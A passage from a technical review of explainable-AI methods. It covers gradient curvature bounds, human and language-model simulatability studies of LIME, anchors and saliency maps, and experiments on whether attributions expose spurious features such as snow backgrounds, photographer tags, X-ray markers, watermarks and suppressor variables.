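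Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived the same two distances for classifiers, one within which the prediction cannot change and one at which some change is certain to alter it. They also showed how to calculate a guaranteed *β* for networks with smooth units by working through the layers. For a function *g* followed by a function *h*, with steepness limits *L* and gradient-change limits *β*, the combined limit is

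*β* ≤ *β_g* *L_h* + *β_h* *L_g*²

The limit can grow quickly with depth. If every layer has *L* = 2 and *β* = 1, it is 6 for two layers, 28 for three and 120 for four. A large limit may only mean that the calculation is too cautious. Entesari and colleagues reduce the problem by calculating limits for changes that start from one particular input, and by penalising a high *β* during training. They tested their methods on the MNIST digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how useful the limits would be for much larger networks.

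Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative for functions of limited steepness if each gradient comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. A bank therefore doesn't need a limit that holds everywhere. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already used a limit on how fast the gradient changes to bound how far an attacker could alter a gradient explanation.

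Wicker and colleagues calculate a different local guarantee. They take a box of inputs around *x₀* and carry the range of every feature forward through the network and back again. This gives a range for each slope that is certain to contain its value everywhere in the box. If the range for savings is 0.1 to 0.3, any increase in savings within the box must raise the score by 0.1 to 0.3 per thousand. The applicant can use this range to answer the question that they could not answer from SHAP values or Integrated Gradients.

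The calculation takes about as long as four ordinary runs of the network. On six datasets, including financial records and medical images, Wicker and colleagues used it to train networks with guaranteed limits on how much their gradients could vary. No other training method they tried gave such guarantees on all six. The calculated ranges always contain the true slopes but can be wider than necessary. If the range for savings were −0.5 to 0.9, the bank could not tell the applicant whether saving more would help, even if the true slopes all lay between 0.1 and 0.3.

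## Do explanations help people predict a model?

An explanation can help someone predict a model even if it rules nothing out with certainty. Experiments test whether explanations do help by having people study some of a classifier's outputs and then predict its outputs on other inputs. Most have found that explanations improved predictions only slightly or not at all, with a few clear exceptions.

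### What a fair test needs

Suppose a network predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 and is right 83 per cent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the network but can judge incomes well could predict most of its outputs by giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases in which the network was wrong half the time, and checked that participants understood this. Always giving the true answer would score 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

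The 2018 user study of anchors did not take this precaution. Its 26 students, all with some training in machine learning, predicted models' outputs for randomly chosen records. For a model of re-arrest, 83 per cent of the predictions they made before seeing any explanation were right. Because the records were chosen at random, we can't tell how much of that accuracy came from understanding the model and how much from common sense about re-arrest.

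The students could also answer "I don't know", and the study measured accuracy only on the questions they answered. For a model of income, students who had seen one anchor answered 43 per cent of the questions and got them all right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89 per cent and got 68 per cent of those right. But out of every 100 questions, the LIME group gave about 61 correct answers and the anchor group only 43, about the same as students with no explanation (44). If the students had tossed a coin for every question they skipped, the anchor group would have given more correct answers than the LIME group, about 72 to 66.

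Knowing when a rule doesn't apply is useful, but which method ranks higher depends on how skipped questions are scored. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question.

A fair test also has to keep the explanations from revealing the answers. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that failed to do this, because people saw explanations for the same inputs whose outputs they had to predict.

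The last requirement is a comparison with people who see the same examples without explanations. Hase and Bansal tested each person before and after adding the explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that people might do better the second time through practice, so they gave each group a different kind of explanation instead. Practice would make explanations look more helpful than they are, so it can't account for the many small effects that Hase and Bansal found.

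### Five methods tested on students

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two networks, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted incomes from census data. In each test, a student saw one of five kinds of explanation. The first two were LIME and anchors. The third, a decision boundary explanation, changed the input step by step until the output flipped. The fourth, a prototype explanation, showed the training example that the model treated as most similar to the input. The fifth combined the other four.

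In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's output, then predicted its output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The edit changed the output half the time.

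The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The text and tabular columns each combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns each combine text and tabular data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.99 | 11.25 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchor | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
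| Prototype | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | 9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Combined | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's 11.25 points on tabular data (*p* = .014) and the prototypes' 9.53 points in the counterfactual test (*p* = .032). If no explanation had any effect, 20 independent comparisons would produce two or more results below .05 about a quarter of the time. These comparisons are not independent, because the table divides the same responses in two ways. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a *p*-value below .0025, and both results are well above that.

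The prototype result also provides little evidence about post-hoc explanations. Hase and Bansal had to replace the network's last layer with one that classifies inputs by their similarity to prototypes, so the students were predicting a different model from the original.

The estimates are too imprecise for the other 18 results to show that the explanations were useless. The 95 per cent confidence interval for LIME on tabular data runs from about 2 to 20 points. For the combined explanations on text, it runs from −7 to 15, which is consistent with a large benefit or some harm. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

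The average change across the five methods was about 6 points in the counterfactual test and 0.2 points in the forward test. Students could see the explanation during the counterfactual test, but for the forward test they had to remember what they had learned, which some found difficult. Practice could account for part of the 6 points.

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Their ratings did not predict whether they got the counterfactual question right. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, and the range was similar on tabular data. The combined explanations had some of the highest ratings but raised accuracy on tabular data by only 0.33 points.

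One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network judged it negative. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited review. LIME listed five words, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04, so a reader would have expected the output to stay the same. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

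### Saliency maps and the utility score

Colin and colleagues tested saliency maps on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed the results of about 240 for each of three tasks. Each person completed three rounds, and in each round saw five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some people saw only the images and predictions, and others also saw maps from one of six methods. Nobody saw a map during the tests, but people could look back at the training images, which reduced the memory problem that Hase and Bansal's students had reported.

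A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network. These maps controlled for the possibility that an extra picture makes people pay more attention even if it contains nothing about the network.

Colin and colleagues measured each method by its **utility score**, which compares people who trained with explanations to people who trained without them. After *K* training examples, it is

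utility = P(prediction with explanations = *f*(*x*)) / P(prediction without explanations = *f*(*x*))

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall score combines the results from the three rounds.

In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves largely by whether the background was grass or snow. People without maps predicted its outputs correctly 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent of the time in the three rounds. People who had trained with Grad-CAM maps scored 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent, on average 1.34 times as high. The same ratio was 1.22 for Occlusion and 1.20 for SmoothGrad, both significant improvements, and 0.95 for the control maps. The images included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so people could not do well just by recognising the animal.

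The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both scored 1.13 and Integrated Gradients scored 1.11, all significantly better than no map. Plain gradients had scored only 1.06 on the huskies and wolves, which was not distinguishable from no effect, so a method that helps on one task may not help on another.

Scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without explanations. On the leaves, people without maps predicted correctly about 75 per cent of the time, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33, which is less than the 1.34 Grad-CAM scored on the huskies and wolves.

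In the third task, ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Again, half the predictions shown were wrong. None of the six methods helped, with utility scores between 0.90 and 1.00.

### When knowing where to look is enough

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why the maps might have failed on the foxes. One was that the maps were less faithful to the network on that task. They tested this by removing each image's pixels in the map's order of importance and recording how far the network's score fell. Faithfulness on this test did not explain the failure. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. With only six methods and three tasks, this is weak evidence that faithfulness makes maps less useful, but it shows that a good score on this test cannot replace testing whether the maps help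 people.

The maps might also have been too complicated. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from how much a standard image format could compress it. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

They favour the explanation that a map shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. For the huskies and wolves, knowing the location was nearly enough. Once a map has drawn people's attention to the background, they can see that it is snow in one picture and grass in another, and quickly form a rule. But if a map highlights a fox's ears, the network might be responding to their shape, size, colour or fur, and the same map fits all four.

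Colin and colleagues tested this idea with a measure of how similar two image patches look to people. Maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted in the two classes looked more alike, and every method highlighted similar-looking regions on the foxes. This fits the idea but doesn't prove it, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The husky network relied on a rule that can be stated in one sentence, but nobody knows whether ResNet-50's confusion about foxes follows a rule that short. If it doesn't, explanations of what mattered in the ears might not have helped either.

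### Letting people experiment

Perhaps people need to test their ideas on a model instead of only looking at examples. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let 173 people do this with models that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People judge this correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with almost 90 per cent for the models, so participants could not predict the models well just by judging the reviews themselves.

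For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident, without changing the experience it described. During training, they saw the model's new output after each edit, and some groups also saw highlighted words that updated as they typed. In the test rounds, the highlights disappeared. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had little time to forget what they had learned. On average, each person saw the model's outputs for about 225 different texts.

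None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. For BERT, a language model trained for this task, people guessed correctly 57.1 per cent of the time without explanations, 56.4 per cent with LIME and 56.6 per cent with Integrated Gradients. The other model was linear, which means it added up a weight for each word, so its weights were a faithful explanation of it. People who saw those weights guessed correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for people who did not. A more faithful explanation would not have solved this problem, because the weights were already faithful.

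One kind of explanation did help people in the editing task. Arora and colleagues trained another linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 hotel reviews. They showed one group its weights as highlights, along with the 20 words it most strongly associated with each class. In the test rounds, this group's edits flipped BERT's output for 31.6 per cent of reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent for people without explanations. However, the group guessed BERT's output correctly only 55.7 per cent of the time, no better than people without explanations. LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help people flip the output in the test rounds.

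People can learn to change a model's output without being able to predict it. Suppose a linear model classifies reviews as fake or genuine by adding up the weights of 100 words, and someone knows that "my" and "family" count towards "fake". They can move the output towards "genuine" by deleting those two words from a review. To predict the output, they would also need to know whether the total is above or below zero, and the other 98 words may outweigh those two.

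For the linear model itself, seeing the weights during training increased the drop in confidence in the test rounds by about 3 points. Arora and colleagues call this significant, but their confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so the result is borderline.

LIME failed even though people paid attention to its highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words 67 per cent of the time, a higher rate than in any other group. But replacing those words reduced BERT's confidence less than replacing words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or by the linear imitation.

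### Simple models, rules and weights

Length may be part of the difficulty. In the apartment price study described earlier, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested a linear model with only two features. According to Arora and colleagues, people could simulate that model but not the one with eight. Both models were completely transparent and used the same kind of arithmetic, but it is much harder to do in one's head with eight numbers than with two.

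In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that the best form of explanation also depends on the data. They asked 340 people to predict the outputs of small neural networks that classified wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible. Each network used six features. Participants saw weights from a linear surrogate model, rules from a decision tree, or both. These surrogates described the network's overall behaviour rather than individual predictions.

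Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People's predictions were significantly less accurate when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them. They also did worse at choosing a change that would flip the output than at predicting the output. With a list of weights, for instance, choosing a change means working backwards from the desired total to the value that would produce it.

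In interviews with 24 other people, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that users of the same explanation reasoned differently. Some people who were given weights estimated the total, while others looked only for the most influential features. In the main study, estimating the total worked less well when the numbers were large. So how well an explanation works depends partly on which shortcut people use, which may be one reason earlier studies disagreed about whether rules or weights are easier to use.

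### Trained models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers train a second model to make the predictions instead. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, used this approach on two language tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and whether evidence supports a claim. They trained two copies of a network to imitate the original model's outputs, one from the text alone and the other from the text plus an explanation. The explanations highlighted single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases gave the best result in 9 of 12 comparisons and raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, by up to 7.9 points.

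However, the second model also received explanations for the test inputs. Sun and colleagues argue that these explanations don't reveal the network's answer, because they contain only words from the text, but the choice of words can reveal it. For example, a method could highlight the first word whenever the network outputs "contradiction" and the last word otherwise. A trained model could learn this code and predict perfectly, although a person would learn nothing about why the network reached its answers.

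It is also unclear how well these scores match human performance. In 2021, Arora and colleagues knew of no automated measure shown to correlate with any human measure of explanation quality. Sun and colleagues say there is a strong correlation, but they cite a study that Arora and colleagues had already discussed, and they did not test people themselves. Their second model had the same architecture as the original, which may make it better than a person at using the same words in the same way as the original.

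### Language models in place of people

A language model can read the examples and explanations in a prompt and answer as a participant would. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues gave seven language models the materials from a human study of two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though some matched people better than others. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to compare explanations built from human-readable concepts, and described this as an approximation that could justify later human studies but not replace them.

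Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments, and found that language models often did well without using the explanations. On several datasets, they scored above 70 per cent when the prompt contained only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong outputs from the classifier, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50 per cent. To score 70 per cent, a language model that predicted every correct output would also have to predict 40 per cent of the errors:

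0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The language models could do this without knowing anything about the classifier if they tended to misclassify the same texts as the classifier. Hase and Bansal's precaution has the same limitation. Balancing the test cases stops people from succeeding by giving the true answer, but not by guessing which inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong.

Adding explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four language models and lowered those of the fourth. On one set of classes, the average score was 71.2 per cent both with a concept that pointed to dentistry and with one made up mainly of academic terms. Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where knowing the task was less of an advantage.

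*ConSim* replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to keep language models from simply solving the task. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the label means. They made up an explanation that only named the predicted class, so an output of "Class 1" came with the concept "surgeon". It beat all the real concept methods, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

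The language models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. But stronger models may also need explanations less. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studied language models' explanations of their own behaviour, found that the same explanations improved the predictions of weak models and worsened those of strong ones. An explanation method's score can therefore depend on which language model makes the predictions.

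In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) make the most extensive comparison with human results. They adapted five human studies for 14 language models and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. Only some of these studies involved predicting outputs, while the others asked, for example, how willing people were to follow a recommendation.

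In the study closest to a simulation test, people learned to predict the results of a formula for blood alcohol. They were right 63.6 per cent of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4 per cent after causal ones and 59.0 per cent after neither. The three conditions came out in the same order for eight of the 14 language models. Chance alone would produce that order one time in six, or for about two of the 14, so eight is a good result, though models trained on similar data are not independent. Because the language models had probably seen the formula in training, Kenny and colleagues replaced it with made-up data, so the people and the language models did different tasks.

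Kenny and colleagues explain why a language model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Let *h₁* and *h₂* be people's average scores with two explanations, and let *e₁* and *e₂* be the amounts by which the language model's scores differ from them. The order is certain to stay the same if

|*e₁* − *e₂*| < |*h₁* − *h₂*|

In the blood alcohol study, counterfactual explanations scored 2.2 points higher than causal ones. A language model that overestimated both scores by 20 points would still rank them correctly, but one that overestimated the causal score by 3 points more than the counterfactual score would reverse them. Most of the differences between methods in Hase and Bansal's study were a few points, so language models are least reliable for the comparisons that researchers would most like to avoid repeating with people. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language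 models to choose which methods to test on people, not to replace those tests.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a model of how people reason. It simulates how people choose among the strategies described in the interviews, weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time needed, and how they forget. It matched participants' answers better than standard machine-learning models did, and it reproduced most of the study's main findings, including the difficulty of remembering rules. But they calibrated and tested it on data from the same study, which covered two datasets and two forms of explanation, so it may not carry over to saliency maps or text.

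Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a smaller number of human answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that adjusting prompts until a language model seems to behave like people is not enough to support conclusions about people. They recommend measuring the difference between human and simulated answers and correcting for it. For example, suppose an explanation raises a language model's accuracy by 6 points over 1,000 questions. Researchers also test people on a random 100 of those questions and find that the explanation raises their accuracy by 4 points less than the language model's. The corrected estimate for people is a gain of 2 points. Under explicit assumptions, this kind of correction gives valid estimates that are more precise than estimates from the human answers alone, but it still requires an experiment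 with people.

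## Do explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature?

Someone who can't predict a network's outputs from a saliency map might still notice that the map highlights something absurd. This would be useful because a network can score well on test data while relying on a spurious feature. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) notes that this can happen when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, since the same accidental patterns occur in both.

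### Snow, email headers and a photographer's tag

To test whether LIME exposes such faults, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

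Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Snow was also easy to suspect because both mistakes pointed to it. Everyone saw a faulty classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME would also have made them distrust a sound one. Colin and colleagues' larger experiment with huskies and wolves, described in the previous section, did have a comparison group and also found that some maps helped.

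Ribeiro and colleagues also found a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity" labelled 94 per cent of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

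The researchers then asked people without expertise in machine learning to read LIME's explanations and delete words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total for each path of participants, the retrained classifiers did much better on religious and atheist websites. The participants didn't know in advance which words were at fault, but they could recognise irrelevant ones in the explanations. An irrelevant patch of pixels is harder to recognise.

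*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known discovery from a saliency map. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain two classifiers of a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For one picture of a horse, the first classifier's map highlighted a photographer's tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

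They checked the finding by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". However, this classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches, and was not a neural network. The second classifier was a deep network, and its map highlighted the horse and rider. Removing the tag hardly affected its output.

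DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks the way several published systems had been trained, with chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show the left and right sides of the body. The two sources used different styles of marker.

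DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between an X-ray from a COVID-19 patient and one from someone without the disease. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the X-ray from the person without the disease and fell about 280-fold for the patient's. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the patient's X-ray as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the odds for the other X-ray more. The maps helped them decide where to look, but the evidence that the networks used the markers came from the swaps.

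### One watermark, three kinds of network

A photographer's tag is often bright, with sharp edges. Some maps highlight such things whatever the network has learned, as the earlier comparison with edge detectors showed. A map might therefore highlight a tag whether or not the network relies on it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection:

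- In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the third, no picture had it.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

To measure performance, they used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the first version, the watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.8, since

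0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8

The first term is the chance that only the dog has the mark. The second counts half of the ties, in which both animals have it or neither does. The networks' actual scores were:

| Watermark in training | Tested with mark mostly on dogs | Tested with mark on half of each | Tested without mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
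| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks relied on the mark. The second group did equally well whether or not the mark was informative. A useful explanation method should distinguish the two groups.

Clark and colleagues tried five methods: Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which uses gradients to approximate SHAP values) and Deconvolution (a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation). They explained each test picture with and without the mark, then divided the average importance of the pixels in the marked area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was usually around 1 without the mark, but with the mark it was around 2 in all three groups of networks. The mark covered 12 per cent of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24 per cent of the total importance.

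They also calculated how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained:

| Method | Whether the picture had the mark | Whether the mark was informative in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

The last column compares only the first two groups of networks. With the third group included, training explained between 8 and 31 per cent, but this was unhelpfully because the networks that had never seen the mark gave it the most importance. An edge detector also highlighted the mark. Moving the mark around the picture gave similar results.

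A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, with overall lightness as the misleading feature. Networks trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness became uninformative. Four of the methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the networks had been trained. Deconvolution did better, because darkening or brightening a picture raised the importance it gave to lightness only in the networks for which lightness had been informative.

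### Were the maps wrong?

Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps depend largely on the brightness and edges of the test picture rather than on what the network learned. Their results are strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't show that the network associates the mark with a class. But the results don't rule out that the maps contain some information about that association, partly because the team discarded the signs of the attributions.

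Suppose the mark covers two pixels. Their attributions might be 0.2 and 0.2 in a network that treats the mark as evidence of a dog, and 0.2 and −0.2 in another network. The average absolute value is 0.2 in both, but the signed totals are 0.4 and 0. In the randomization tests described earlier, keeping the signs made a large difference for Integrated Gradients.

Signs might have mattered here too. The networks trained without the mark did worse when it appeared mostly on dogs (0.85) than when it appeared equally on both animals (0.87). This suggests that the unfamiliar mark tended to push their scores towards "cat", while it pushed the first group's scores towards "dog". Maps without signs can't show that difference. The worse result also means that the mark affected networks that had never seen it, so a map that highlighted it was not necessarily unfaithful.

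The figure of 3 per cent may also understate the effect of training, because the analysis seems to pool pictures with and without the mark. For example, suppose the ratio is always 1 for pictures without the mark, while for marked pictures it is always 2 in one group of networks and 1.8 in the other. Training would then explain only about 1 per cent of the variation, even though anyone could tell the groups apart from a single marked picture. The distributions that Clark and colleagues plotted are better evidence. For marked pictures, the distributions for the first two groups were hard to tell apart by eye, except with LRP-αβ.

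The methods' settings may also have contributed. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the marked area less importance when the mark was present than when it was absent. We would expect this from methods that in effect multiply by the input, because the bright mark now had values near zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the mark.

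The developers of LRP do not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to a defence is *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), which Lapuschkin co-wrote and which appeared seven weeks before Clark's paper. It describes LRP as performing notably well "provided the method is used to its full potential". Clark and colleagues used default settings, so a defender could argue that better ones would have worked. They anticipate this objection, replying that tuning a method usually requires pictures in which someone has already marked the right answer, and a person looking for an unknown fault has none. For LRP-αβ, they also used the same parameter values that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for neural networks.

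Two earlier results suggest that Clark's conclusion does not hold in every case. In Lapuschkin's paper, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider even though the tag was in the picture. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired pictures, training produced maps that did not highlight a baboon the network did not need. Clark and colleagues tested one basic type of network and accept that other types might behave differently.

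Comparing classes might also make maps more specific. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) too object that attributions highlight irrelevant features along with important ones. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, they use competition between the classes to focus the maps.

### Features that cancel noise

A network can have a good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose a thermometer is meant to detect an illness *z*, which is 1 for people who are ill and −1 for people who are well, but the temperature of the room, *η*, affects the reading. A second thermometer measures only the room:

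*x₁* = *z* + *η*

*x₂* = *η*

The second reading can't show who is ill by itself, because the room's temperature doesn't depend on whether a person is ill. But the model *x₁* − *x₂* gives *z* + *η* − *η* = *z*, which is always right. Statisticians call a feature like *x₂* a **suppressor**. Similarly, a network might use the visible parts of a watermark in a photograph to work out what an ear under the watermark looks like.

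In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that most popular methods give the suppressor some importance in a more general version of this example. In the thermometer example, the gradient is (1, −1), so the two thermometers look equally important. Tests that remove features also give *x₂* credit, because without it the model's output is *z* + *η* and its average squared error rises from 0 to the variance of *η*.

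Whether this is a mistake depends on the question being asked. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be associated with the label, so they count any importance given to *x₂* as an error. But the model uses *x₂*, which matters to someone who wants to know what would happen if the second thermometer broke. Chen and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they asked whether Shapley values should be true to the model or true to the data.

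This distinction matters when looking for shortcuts. If a map highlights a watermark because the network uses it to cancel noise, removing the mark's influence could make the network worse. Clark's second group of networks may have used the mark this way, and they did equally well on all three kinds of test picture. But noise cancelling can't explain the whole result, because networks trained without the mark couldn't have learned to cancel it, and their maps gave it the most importance.

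One way to leave out suppressors is to measure how each feature varies with the model's output, instead of using the model's weights. In the thermometer example, the model's output is exactly *z*, so

Cov(*x₁*, output) = Cov(*z* + *η*, *z*) = 1

Cov(*x₂*, output) = Cov(*η*, *z*) = 0

This approach, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, assigns importance only to the first thermometer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to individual predictions of non-linear models by applying a similar transformation to the weights of a local surrogate such as LIME's.

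Gjølbye and colleagues tested their method on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial pictures with known answers. *EXACT* (2024) explains that some of these pictures contain a T or L shape hidden in smoothed noise. The smoothing makes the noise inside a shape resemble the noise just outside it, so a model can use the outside pixels to subtract noise from the shape. Many methods highlight those outside pixels, which the benchmark counts as an error. Gjølbye and colleagues' method made fewer such errors than the alternatives. This makes it better at finding features associated with the label, but these scores don't show that it is better at finding everything the model uses.

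### Can people find a fault they don't know about?

Even a map that highlights the right feature helps only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) trained a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animal in them as the animal paired with that background in training. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried put much of the importance on the background.

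They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether they would recommend each classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the faulty classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more decisively, with medians of 1 or 2, and most said that its predictions had revealed the fault.

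In this study, the maps were therefore of some help. However, the testers could compare each map with an obvious expectation, that a classifier of dogs should look at the dog. In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the researchers told only some of the 200 participants about the possible spurious features. One group saw predictions without explanations. Others saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the training examples that most influenced the prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen. The median ratings, on the same scale, were:

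| What people saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

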